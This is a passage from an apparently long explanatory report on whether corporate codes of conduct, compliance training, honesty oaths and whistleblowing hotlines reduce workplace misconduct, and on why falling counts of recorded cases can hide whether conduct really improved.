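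The arithmetic has a simpler explanation. Take only one control, enforcement, and some invented correlations. Let the existence of a code have a correlation of −0.04 with misconduct and 0.30 with enforcement, since companies with codes are more likely to punish violations. Let enforcement have a correlation of −0.40 with misconduct. The coefficient for a code's existence, with enforcement held constant, is then

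(−0.04 − (−0.40 × 0.30)) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) = 0.09

Companies with codes enforce their rules more, and enforcement goes with less misconduct. Based on these numbers, enforcement alone would give codes a correlation of −0.12 with misconduct. The actual correlation is only −0.04, so the code itself has a positive coefficient when enforcement is held constant.

The calculation compares companies that enforce their rules equally. For example, two makers of hospital scanners might both ignore bribery, though only one has a code. That company has written a rule and lets its salesmen break it, so it may be worse than the other in other ways. Perhaps it wrote the code after a scandal, or to satisfy a regulator. The code did not necessarily make its salesmen more dishonest.

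Holding enforcement constant also removes one of the main ways a code could reduce misconduct. A manager can hardly dismiss a salesman for breaking a rule that nobody wrote down, and a comparison at equal levels of enforcement leaves out any effect the code has by making such dismissals possible. For someone deciding whether to adopt a code, the unadjusted correlation is the more useful starting point, and it was close to zero.

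The positive coefficient could arise because hollow codes make people cynical, or because companies that were already troubled adopted codes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow companies before and after they adopted a code, or assign codes at random.

### How good the evidence on enforcement is

Schell-Busey also found that employees who agreed more strongly that their company enforced its code reported modestly better company behavior (r = 0.14, interval 0.01 to 0.28), though only two studies contributed to this estimate. For top management's support, the correlation across five studies was 0.23 (interval 0.17 to 0.29). Converted to d, these correlations are about 0.29 for enforcement and 0.46 for management support, compared with 0.17 for having a code at all.

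But as in Treviño and Weaver's surveys, the same employee usually rates both the program and the conduct, and this common-source bias can inflate the correlation. Misconduct can also affect how employees rate enforcement. An employee who sees a colleague keep his job after padding his expenses learns both that misconduct occurs and that the company tolerates it.

Whether a company has a code is more a matter of fact than whether it enforces one, so an employee's general opinion of the company should distort the answer less. Part of the gap between the correlations for existence and enforcement may therefore come from how researchers measure them. Measurement is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, but it is a reason not to assume that stricter enforcement would reduce misconduct by as much as the strong correlation implies.

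Vignettes offer a partial check, because the researcher can add a penalty to the story at random. Schell-Busey pooled seven results, most of them from vignettes, that compared people who faced enforcement with people who did not. The average was 0.18 for judgments and 0.38 for intentions. Neither was significant, though the interval for intentions (−0.003 to 0.76) only just included zero. She gives two possible explanations for why the survey results were significant and these were not, and both fit her data. A yes-or-no measure of enforcement may hide differences of degree, which would weaken the pooled result, or the survey results may be significant because their methods are weaker.

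In some vignettes, Simpson (2002) told students and executives that an illegal act would impress top management, win their peers' admiration or lead to promotion. These rewards made almost no difference to participants' judgments or intentions, with effects averaging about −0.01. Top management's support for ethics also made almost no difference. These results are weak evidence against the views that pay or leaders matter most, because they come from one researcher and participants gave up nothing real by refusing a promotion in a story.

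The case for enforcement therefore depends mainly on correlations that agree in direction, though theories of deterrence and learning also support it. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of code enforcement, notes that the meta-analytic conclusion comes from a limited number of studies. That conclusion is still better supported than the claim that a code works by itself.

### Who responds to a code

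The main finding of *Good apples in good barrels* is that conscientious people respond more to code enforcement than less conscientious people do. A simple deterrence theory does not easily explain this, because it implies that punishment should matter most to people who would otherwise cheat. The study instead draws on norm focus theory, which holds that norms guide people mainly when their attention is on them. In this view, enforcement reminds employees of the rule and shows them that the company takes it seriously, and conscientious employees are more likely to act on the reminder.

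Simpson found a pattern closer to deterrence. In her vignettes, formal penalties had more effect on people who scored low on morality, while informal ones, such as the disapproval of others, had more effect on people who scored high. The two findings can both be true because conscientiousness means being careful and dutiful, which is different from having strong moral views. A careful person may well pay more attention to what the company punishes.

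Harrington (1996) studied codes and information systems and found that a general code had no overall effect on judgments, but did affect people who tended to deny responsibility for what happens to others. She concluded that a code makes it clearer to these people who is responsible and leaves them fewer excuses. A company's code could therefore influence the few employees whose behavior is most worrying, even if the average employee doesn't change.

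Later research has paid more attention to what companies do with their codes. Babri and colleagues reviewed 100 empirical papers from mid-2005 to mid-2016, but grouped them by topic and did not pool the effects. In *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), Kaptein tested a code's existence, content and communication, as well as managers' efforts to embed it. The full model explained 32% of the variation in unethical behavior that employees had observed.

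Researchers made this shift partly out of necessity. Schell-Busey pointed out in 2009 that so many companies have a code that it is hard to find a comparison group without one. She urged researchers to use experiments and vignettes instead, in which they could randomly assign the code, its enforcement and the behavior of top managers.

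## What experiments on codes, training and pledges found

The main doubt about the surveys is that companies with codes may differ from others in other ways. Random assignment removes that doubt by letting chance decide who gets a code or a course. Suppose the scanner maker has 1,000 salesmen and a computer randomly picks 500 to take a course on bribery. The two groups will have about the same share of honest people, strict bosses and impossible sales targets, and will also be alike in ways nobody thought to measure. If the trained salesmen then pay fewer bribes than the rest, by more than chance would explain, the course caused the difference.

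Experiments are limited to what a company or a volunteer will accept. Researchers can assign a document or a short course at random, but few companies would let them do the same with bosses, bonuses or dismissals. Most experiments therefore test the cheapest parts of a compliance program and measure behavior within minutes, in a game or a hypothetical dilemma.

### Reading a policy

Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less More?*, randomly assigned 1,235 employees of an international technology company to four groups. One group received a 19-page anti-bribery policy in standard legal language, one a two-page version, one a single page with illustrations, and one no policy. Everyone then took a test on the rules, was asked how normal they thought bribery was, and played a game for real money in which they could engage in bribery.

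None of the three documents improved employees' knowledge of the rules or reduced bribery compared with no policy, and no version did better than another. With about 309 people in each group, comparing one document with no policy had roughly a 70% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, Schell-Busey's average for the effect of codes on individual behavior. Combining the three policy groups raises the chance to about 86%. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one smaller than 0.2.

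The setting was realistic. The company had introduced a new code of conduct in March 2021 and was preparing its first anti-corruption policy that fall, according to Radical Compliance's *Study*, a commentary on a blog for compliance officers. The group without a policy therefore already worked under a code. Employees also may not have needed the policy to pass the test. One question asked which of four scenarios did not raise a red flag, and people who thought bribery was simply wrong tended to score better, regardless of what they had read.

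Employees also read the policy only once. A company might repeat the message for years, or give employees a tool that answers questions about their own situation. The blog's author thinks such a tool would work better than any fixed document.

More importantly, nobody could lose a job over a bribe in the game, so the experiment tested whether a policy informs or persuades people, not whether it deters them by giving the company grounds for dismissal. Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on Policies* collected reactions to the experiment. One reader said that companies have policies so that they can point to something when they fire an employee. Another called policies a "comfort blanket", and a third thought companies need them mostly to signal that compliance matters and to keep regulators happy. These are only a few readers, but they follow the field closely, and none of them expected the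 document itself to prevent much misconduct.

A code for a whole profession seems to have done no better. Chuniversiteit's *Does ACM’s code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* summarizes an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Researchers gave students and professional software developers work dilemmas and told some of them to consider the code, but this had little effect on their decisions.

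### How a code is written

One possible explanation for these results is that the companies' codes were badly written. In early 2015, researchers invited 4,659 managers at a multinational European company to an online experiment, and 1,005 took part. A group of 95 read no code. The others each read one of ten versions of a one-page code for an invented company and did a short training exercise on it. Every version had the same rules but a different feature, such as pictures of correct behavior, examples of violations or a foreword from top management.

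The managers then rated how likely they were to do four things, such as accepting a business partner's VIP ticket to a Formula One race or warning a friend to sell shares before bad results came out. The ratings added up to a score between 4 and 24, with higher scores indicating worse intentions. Managers without a code averaged 7.61 and those with any code averaged 6.57. This difference (d of about 0.31) is close to the 0.28 that Schell-Busey found for individual intentions.

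The researchers nevertheless concluded that a code's effect depends on its design rather than its mere existence, because only some versions did significantly better than no code. The version with strict limits and no signatures did best, at 6.05, followed by one with pictures of correct behavior, at 6.15. Versions with examples did not differ significantly from no code.

This conclusion goes beyond the data. Each version had only about 91 readers, so even if all ten worked equally well, chance alone would give their averages a standard deviation of about 0.35. The actual standard deviation is also about 0.35. A foreword that stressed the company's values (6.52) passed the significance test and one that warned against violations (6.63) failed it, although their averages are only 0.11 apart. The experiment is stronger evidence that reading a code improves what managers say they would do than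 that one design works better than another.

Later work has not settled how codes should be designed. In *Effective, but not all the time*, Kotzian, Stöber and colleagues (2021) kept a code's content the same but varied its tone and whether the executive board had signed it. The board's signature improved participants' intentions, but whether the tone was positive or negative made no difference. In the 2015 experiment, however, the strict version did slightly worse with signatures (6.46) than without them.

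About half of the Fortune 100 companies' codes use phrases like "we value integrity", while the rest refer to "employees" or use the company's name. Researchers expected the warmer "we" wording to make people more loyal and therefore more honest, but they found the opposite, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company’s Code of Conduct Encouraging … Misconduct?* (2020). In their first experiment, 120 people read one of two versions of a code and then reported how many of ten math puzzles they had solved, five of which were impossible. People who read the "we" version claimed to have solved an average of 2.83 of the impossible puzzles, compared with 2.06 for those who read the formal version.

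The researchers then hired 151 freelancers for several weeks of data entry and offered a $2 bonus for finishing enough of one task. The freelancers reported their own totals and believed nobody could check them. In the first week, 40% of those with the "we" code inflated their results, compared with 14% of those with the formal code and 25% of those with no code. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between the two codes is probably too large to be due to chance, but neither code differs clearly from having none. Further tests suggested that people who read "we" expected the organization to be more forgiving and its punishments milder, which may explain the gap.

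*The Ethical Perils of Personal, Communal Relations* reports experiments with 1,443 participants in total, along with data on large American companies. Among 188 manufacturers, those that used "we" in their codes had more violations reported in the news. The company finding is a correlation, and companies that choose friendly language may differ in other ways.

Francesca Gino, a former Harvard professor, wrote the paper on "we" with two co-authors. A journal retracted one of her other papers in 2021, and in 2023 Harvard asked journals to retract three more over concerns about data tampering. A project called Many Co-Authors then asked Gino's 143 co-authors whether she had helped collect the data for each study in 138 papers. Gino denies wrongdoing. In *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project*, on her website, she objects that the project gave others an opportunity to blame her for their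 own flawed studies. The paper on "we" is not one of the four, but a company should not rewrite its code because of it until researchers outside the original team have repeated the experiments and confirmed the results.

### Training

The best evidence that training can reduce misconduct comes from a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides people into groups. In 2010, the share of the American qualification exam for investment advisers that covered rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, and technical material replaced it. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older version, which had more on rules and ethics, were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. If 8 in 1,000 advisers who passed the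 newer version committed misconduct in a year, about 6 in 1,000 who passed the older one would.

Advisers who had passed the older version of the exam were also more likely to leave employers during scandals. Kowaleski and colleagues infer that the exam affected what advisers considered acceptable, as well as which rules they knew. But these advisers had entered the profession earlier, so the groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

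Candidates have to study the rules for the exam and can't work as advisers until they pass, while the employees at the technology company could skim the 19-page policy document without consequence. The two results are compatible if people learn rules only when they have a reason to.

Training in ordinary management may also reduce misconduct. Malesky's *Do better managers bribe less?* describes a field experiment that randomly assigned Vietnamese firms to management courses and measured bribes from their detailed accounting books. Firms in the course paid less than one-fifth as much in bribes as firms in a placebo group, a difference of $227 a month. They also complied better with regulations.

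There are two likely reasons. A well-run firm has less need to break regulations to stay competitive, so inspectors have fewer violations to demand bribes over. Its managers can also track more closely how subordinates spend the firm's money. If the second reason is right, the scanner maker might prevent more bribes by improving its accounts department than by sending its salesmen another policy. The measure of bribery is also better than in most experiments because the bribes were real, though some firms may have kept bribes out of their books.

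Evidence on ordinary ethics training is less encouraging. U4's *The effectiveness of integrity led anti-corruption interventions* (2022), a review for people who work against corruption, finds little evidence that integrity training or codes of conduct have reduced it. In the experiment with 1,005 managers, those who had attended more of the company's own training sessions were more willing to report others, but their own intentions were no better once the researchers adjusted for differences such as rank and region. The researchers had not assigned this training at random, so the result is weak evidence of what the training caused.

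In a field experiment with Ukrainian law students, a researcher randomly assigned some of them to take an integrity course. All the students later played a bribery game as go-betweens. The course alone had little effect on corrupt behavior. But the researcher also told some students, chosen at random, that most of their peers had completed the course. These students overestimated their peers' honesty and behaved more honestly themselves.

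### What colleagues do

Köbis and colleagues also found that employees who thought bribery was normal were more likely to engage in it, whichever document they had read. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the causation could run the other way. Someone willing to pay a bribe may assume, or prefer to think, that others would do the same.

Experiments that change people's beliefs about how common corruption is suggest that these beliefs affect behavior. In one, some participants saw short messages implying that corruption was rare, then played a corruption game. They were significantly less corrupt than the other participants. *Social norms of corruption in the field* tested 311 people in a mobile laboratory before, during and after a poster campaign with a similar message in a medium-sized South African town. While the posters were up, people thought bribery was less common and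 bribed less often in a game. This study compared different periods, so another change in the town could have contributed.

Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions*, tested rules, punishment and colleagues' behavior together. They asked 374 American managers to imagine Alex, a new manager choosing a supplier. One potential supplier sends Alex an expensive phone. Participants rated how likely Alex was to keep it, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

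The story varied at random in three ways. The company's code either told employees to return all gifts or didn't mention them. The punishment was either possible dismissal and prosecution, or a warning and some training. Alex's colleagues either returned all gifts or kept them. The table gives the average ratings.

| Code and punishment | Colleagues return gifts | Colleagues keep gifts |
|---|---|---|
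| Vague code, weak punishment | 2.22 | 5.18 |
| Vague code, strong punishment | 1.75 | 5.59 |
| Clear code, weak punishment | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Clear code, strong punishment | 1.93 | 4.27 |

Colleagues' behavior changed the rating by about 3 points on average. When colleagues returned gifts, the code and the punishment hardly mattered. When colleagues kept them, a clear code with strong punishment lowered the rating by 0.91 points compared with a vague code and weak punishment, while a clear code with weak punishment had almost no effect. This fits the survey evidence that enforcement matters more than having a code.

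Koetz and Hudson also conclude that strong punishment backfires when the rules are vague, because employees see it as a sign that the rules are for show. The averages only weakly support this. When colleagues kept gifts, strong punishment raised the rating from 5.18 to 5.59, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

They asked about Alex because people tend to underestimate how much others influence them. In a preliminary study with 275 people, participants whose story had a clear code, strong punishment and colleagues who kept gifts mentioned colleagues' behavior 22 times as a reason for Alex to keep the phone, but only 3 times as a reason for keeping it themselves. Still, a guess about an invented manager is very different from real conduct, and the story gave participants little information besides the three things that varied.

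*Bribery in the workplace* describes an experiment with real bribes in the maternity wards of five public hospitals in Morocco. The researcher threatened to tell health workers' colleagues about their involvement in taking bribes from patients. Workers then took fewer bribes in wards where bribery was common, but not where it was less common. Interviews and observation suggested that workers tolerate some bribery until the ward gets a bad reputation, which reflects on everyone who works there. Workers in the worst wards changed the most, so people don't simply copy their colleagues. Five hospitals are a small sample to generalize from, and the paper reports that the threat could do harm where it did not work.

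### Oaths and moral reminders

Many companies ask employees to sign a statement that they have read the code and will follow it. For years, the best-known evidence for such pledges was a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Gino, the behavioral scientist Dan Ariely and others. They reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. One of their experiments used records from a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top appeared to report about 10% more miles driven, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

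In 2020, the same researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments with almost 5,800 participants and found no benefit from signing first. The next year, three researchers presented evidence on their blog, Data Colada, that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely and Gino both deny falsifying data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that another journal retracted a second Ariely paper, on deadlines, in September 2026 after the Data Colada team found signs of tampering.

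In another much-cited study of moral reminders, *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. The students then scored their own work on a set of number puzzles and were paid for each one they claimed to have solved. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles. The result suggested that a code could work as a reminder, almost regardless of its content.

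Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, following a plan published in advance. In the main analysis, people who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.31, which rules out anything close to the original benefit. Retraction Watch notes that in 2024 the journal that published the 2008 paper attached a formal warning to it about "the replicability of the results".

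Explicit oaths have done better. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money, reported their income and paid tax on what they reported, so they could keep more by lying. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one cut evasion by almost half. Chance alone would have produced about one significant result in 21 tests. The figure for the best oath is probably somewhat too high, because the top result among 21 is usually partly luck.

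Experts did poorly at predicting which oaths would work best, so a company can't rely on its lawyers to guess the right wording. Timing is also a problem, because participants promised honesty immediately before they reported their income, while an employee who signs a code in January may not be tempted to break it until October. A company could come closer to the experiment by putting the promise on the expense form, but employees who sign it repeatedly might stop thinking about it.

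### What the experiments decide between the four views

The adviser exam result is the hardest to explain by culture or pay alone. Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and so would have had similar managers and pay schemes. The version of the exam they had passed still predicted their misconduct. This supports the view that programs work, although it applies to demanding training and a test with consequences, which few companies require.

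The results for documents favor the other three views, which all predict that a code alone will do little, but the experiments can't distinguish among those views. Testing a policy on its readers also can't show why the company wrote it. The experiments therefore can't show whether programs are window dressing in Krawiec's sense, since a sincere company and a cynical one could both hand out a policy that has no effect.

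These experiments give the culture view the most direct support, but only for its claims about colleagues. None of them randomly assigned employees to honest or dishonest leaders. They also provide little evidence about pay, since people who got a code or an oath could usually gain as much by cheating as those who did not. Experiments on performance goals vary that incentive directly.

These results give a compliance officer with a fixed budget reason to spend less time polishing the policy and more on payment controls, training that employees can fail, and dealing with violations that everyone in the office can see. The evidence for dealing with visible violations still relies heavily on surveys and hypothetical scenarios. A company could test whether it works by introducing stricter audits and discipline at randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the rest, if it could count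 violations without relying on the audits.

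## Why fewer recorded cases may not mean less misconduct

A company that tightens its audits will often find more violations, even if its employees commit fewer. The number of recorded cases depends on two things:

recorded cases = acts of misconduct × chance of detection

A compliance program can change both, so the recorded cases alone do not show whether conduct improved. This problem is the detection confound.

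### How a program changes the count

Suppose employees at the scanner maker commit 100 violations a year and the company detects 10% of them, so it records 10 cases. It then introduces a good program that cuts violations to 70 a year. Better audits and a trusted hotline also raise the detection rate to 20%, so the company records 14 cases.

Suppose instead that the company had made hotline callers give their names, and managers had punished a few of them. Employees would still commit 100 violations, but the chance of detecting each one would halve, so the company would record only 5.

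| | Violations | Chance of detection | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any program | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Good program | 70 | 20% | 14 |
| Program that frightens reporters | 100 | 5% | 5 |

A board that saw only the last column would scrap the good program and keep the harmful one.

If the chance of detecting misconduct doubles, recorded cases fall only if misconduct falls by more than half. Recorded cases are therefore especially hard to interpret for programs meant to deter misconduct, because these programs work by raising the chance of detection. If that chance rises from one in twenty to one in five, as in the earlier bribery example, the number of recorded bribes will fall only if bribery falls by more than three-quarters.

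National figures have the same weakness. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out that the US government does not measure corporate crime rates, and uses three substitutes: reports of suspicious financial activity, consumers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and whistleblowers' complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). All three rose over a decade. Companies may have broken the law more often, but people may also have become more willing to complain or learned where to do so.

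Public records also omit most of the misconduct that companies themselves know about. *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) examined confidential records from several large multinationals and found that each had confirmed, on average, more than two cases of financial misconduct a week. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* puts the average at 121 a year. The article contrasts this with one case in four years and four months, a period in which a company with the average rate would confirm more than 500. A few large companies may not be typical, but a clean public record doesn't mean that a company has no known violations.

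### Programs that follow scandals

Companies often adopt programs because of misconduct. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, traces modern programs to the 1970s and 1980s, when American defense contractors agreed on internal policies after scandals in which many of them had defrauded the government. He also counts 530 firms that federal courts ordered to create all or part of a program between 2002 and 2016.

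This selection can make a useful program look harmful. Suppose 100 troubled companies would each have 20 violations a year without a program, and 100 others would each have 5. The program cuts a company's violations by a quarter, but 80 of the troubled companies adopt it and only 20 of the others do. Companies with the program average 12.75 violations, compared with 8 at companies without it. A researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that the program increased misconduct by more than half.

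Selection can also flatter programs, if honest managers are more likely to build elaborate ones.

Researchers can control for lasting differences between companies by following the same ones before and after they adopt a program. But a company that adopts one after a scandal has usually just had a worse year than normal. If the scanner maker's salesmen pay 10 bribes in a typical year and 18 in the year of the scandal, a return to 10 would look like a success even if the program did nothing. Journalists and prosecutors also watch the company more closely after the scandal, which raises the number of recorded cases. These two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

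### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Researchers can separate detection from conduct by studying a case where scrutiny rose too suddenly for anyone to change their behavior first. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies were Andersen clients when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. They all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old books carefully. Journalists and investors were also searching Andersen's former clients for the next scandal.

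The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could reveal it but could not have deterred anyone from starting it.

They assumed that misconduct had been equally common in both groups, and that the new scrutiny uncovered all of it at Andersen's former clients. On those assumptions, the normal chance of detection is the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former Andersen clients caught. Their figures imply that about 14.4% of former Andersen clients and 4.9% of the others had a restatement, which is a correction to published accounts (the researchers left out clerical errors). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so normal scrutiny would have revealed about a third of these problems.

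| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct leading to SEC enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33% of frauds get caught, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate combines restatements with the frauds that auditors exposed, since the new auditors were in a good position to find both. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud and later got caught. Dividing that by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with an interval from 7% to 14%. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled the lawsuits against them before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

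Andersen's clients may have been more dishonest to begin with, since Enron was one of them. The researchers checked eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They also repeated the comparison for misconduct that came to light between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The gap disappeared for restatements and SEC enforcement. For class actions, other companies were still caught at only 0.63 times the rate of former Andersen clients. Chance could explain that difference, but with only 53 cases the check is weak.

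The assumption that all misconduct came to light is surely false. By one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved with them to a new firm. If some fraud stayed hidden, the true chance of detection is below a third and fraud is more common than the researchers estimate. But nervous new auditors may also have demanded corrections that other auditors would have let pass, which would make detection at other companies look worse than it was. The 10% figure is also based on applying a detection rate from accounting cases to all securities fraud. Using the 47% rate for class actions instead lowers the figure to about 7%.

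If a company normally detects a third of its frauds, recorded cases could triple through better detection alone. That estimate is an average for large companies two decades ago, and it doesn't show whether companies with better programs detect more.

Studies that count official violations could therefore miss even a worthwhile improvement. Dyck and colleagues calculate that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would repay its compliance costs of $19.9 billion a year if it lowered the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%. But if the chance of detection also rose from 33% to 37%, the number of companies caught would not fall.

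### Estimating fraud and detection separately

If 3% of companies have a recorded fraud, 30% could be committing fraud with one in ten of them caught, or 6% could be committing it with half caught. Some researchers try to distinguish between these possibilities with statistical models instead of a natural experiment. The models use one equation for the chance that a company commits fraud and another for the chance that the fraud is detected, and estimate both together.

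To distinguish a change in misconduct from a change in detection, a researcher needs something that affects only one of them. A sudden fall in a company's share price might work, because lawyers then search its financial reports for misstatements they can sue over. If the fall came from a slump that managers could not have foreseen, it would affect detection but not their earlier decisions about whether to commit fraud. If companies hit by the slump had twice as many recorded frauds as otherwise similar companies, the difference would then come from detection.

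This comparison shows only that the detection rate doubled, which could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. To estimate the actual level, researchers have to assume a mathematical form for the two probabilities, and the data may not show whether that form is right. Dyck and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all misconduct at Andersen's former clients came to light, an assumption that is at least easier to judge.

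The models' results vary widely. Dyck and colleagues report that a 2010 study of 3,297 newly public companies, by Wang and others, implies that 10% to 15% committed fraud. Hahn and colleagues (2016) estimated 15% for the kind of accounting misconduct the SEC investigates. Zakolyukina (2018) estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and that only 6% of this manipulation came to light. Part of the gap exists because Zakolyukina's measure includes milder violations. But for restatements, a roughly comparable measure, Dyck and colleagues estimated that 41% of companies misreported and a third of the problems came to light.

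A researcher could evaluate a compliance program with such a model by including the program in both equations. For the good program at the scanner maker, an accurate model would show that violations fell by 30% and detection doubled. But the model would not remove the selection problem, since troubled companies might still be more likely to have a program.

### Hotline reports and lawsuits

Researchers can also look at outcomes, such as lawsuits, that a company can't improve just by ignoring complaints. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 American public companies. If more reports simply meant more misconduct, companies with the most reports should also face the most lawsuits.

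Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier draft. When a company's use of its system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers deal with problems before they grow into lawsuits. They found no evidence that companies with more heavily used systems had more complaints to regulators.

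But companies that used their systems heavily were also older and more profitable, and their accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Among the larger companies for which governance data were available, the better governed ones used their systems more. Any of these differences might explain why companies that used their systems heavily had fewer lawsuits. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because a company that hears of a complaint early may pay the victim before anyone sues. These results are good evidence against treating many reports as a bad sign, but weaker evidence that encouraging more reports would reduce a company's lawsuits, let alone its misconduct.

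*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) uses companies' financial reporting and taxes to measure changes in their behavior. After employees made whistleblowing allegations against a company, it misreported less and avoided taxes less aggressively than comparison companies for at least two years. This suggests that the threat of exposure can change conduct. But employees may be most likely to speak up when a company's behavior is at its worst, in which case some improvement would follow anyway.

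### Testing a program with a company's own data

Companies have records that outside researchers rarely see, but they may not use them well. In a survey of compliance officers that Soltes cites, only 70% of companies tried to measure what their programs achieved, and only half of those were reasonably confident in their measures. Many companies judge training by how many employees complete it, which Soltes compares to judging a teacher by how many students hand in their final exams.

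He proposes a separate test for each part of a program. For a hotline, the company would use regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It would adjust the number of calls in each period for factors such as how easy the hotline is to reach, how quickly staff respond and how many people could call. If calls still rose, the company would attribute the rise to more alleged misconduct. But fear is hard to measure, so if a new manager starts punishing callers, the regression might show an unexplained drop in calls, which the company could mistake for better behavior.

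In a field test for *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies about possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Because he sent the reports himself, he did not have to guess how much misconduct there was to report. At 20% of the companies he ran into at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that didn't work.

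More than 90% of companies replied promptly, which is evidence that most hotlines are not just for show. But 13% discouraged anonymous reports, and companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so. Employees may therefore find it hardest to report misconduct at the companies where it is most common.

A prompt reply also doesn't mean anyone will investigate. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody had investigated them adequately. The company later found that callers had reported one theft scheme more than seven times over two years. It lost over $100,000, but might have lost only $7,000 if it had acted on the first call.

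To evaluate training, Soltes recommends testing employees before and after the course, with questions drawn at random from the same bank. Otherwise, the second test might be easier. Another test weeks or months later would show how much they remember. He also recommends checking whether trained employees commit fewer violations than similar untrained ones, but warns that this comparison assumes training doesn't affect people's ability to avoid detection. A salesman who learns from the course which payments auditors check could use that knowledge to hide a bribe. Assigning the course at random would not solve this problem, because it makes the groups alike only before the course.

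To evaluate its discipline, a company has to count the violations it did not punish. Nine punishments suggest strict enforcement if there were nine violations, but not if there were fifty and the company punished only junior employees. Soltes suggests testing whether senior employees and top earners get lighter penalties for the same offense. But this test includes only recorded violations, so the records may look fair even if managers never record violations by their best salesman.

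Software that scans payments or emails may catch misconduct that people missed, but employees may stop reporting what they see because they assume the software will find it. Soltes therefore recommends comparing total detection, including reports from employees, with and without the software.

### What a falling count of reports can show

If a company's hotline reports fall from 100 a year to 60, misconduct may have fallen by 40%, or employees may have become 40% less likely to report it. The count would be the same in either case.

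Many executives treat fewer reports as success. In an article on Stubben and Welch's research published by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotline services, compliance officers described leadership teams whose stated goal was zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it.

Soltes gives the example of 21st Century Fox. When people accused the company of ignoring a television host's inappropriate conduct, it responded that no employee had ever reported such conduct on its hotline. People familiar with the company's practices said that nobody there had talked about having a hotline, though the company insisted that it had one. At a large company, no reports at all probably means that employees don't know about the hotline or don't trust it.

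Few reports can even accompany more misconduct. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which misconduct brought only mild punishment. Almost nobody reported it, and misconduct was more common with a reporting system than without one. A manager who looked only at the reports would have missed the problem, though the experiment may not reflect what happens in real companies.

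A drop in recorded cases is more informative if the chance of detection has stayed the same. Suppose the scanner maker records 14 cases in the first year of its good program and 8 in the third. If it still detects 20% of violations, then violations have fallen from 70 to 40. The company can't assume that its detection rate held steady, though it can check this for some offenses.

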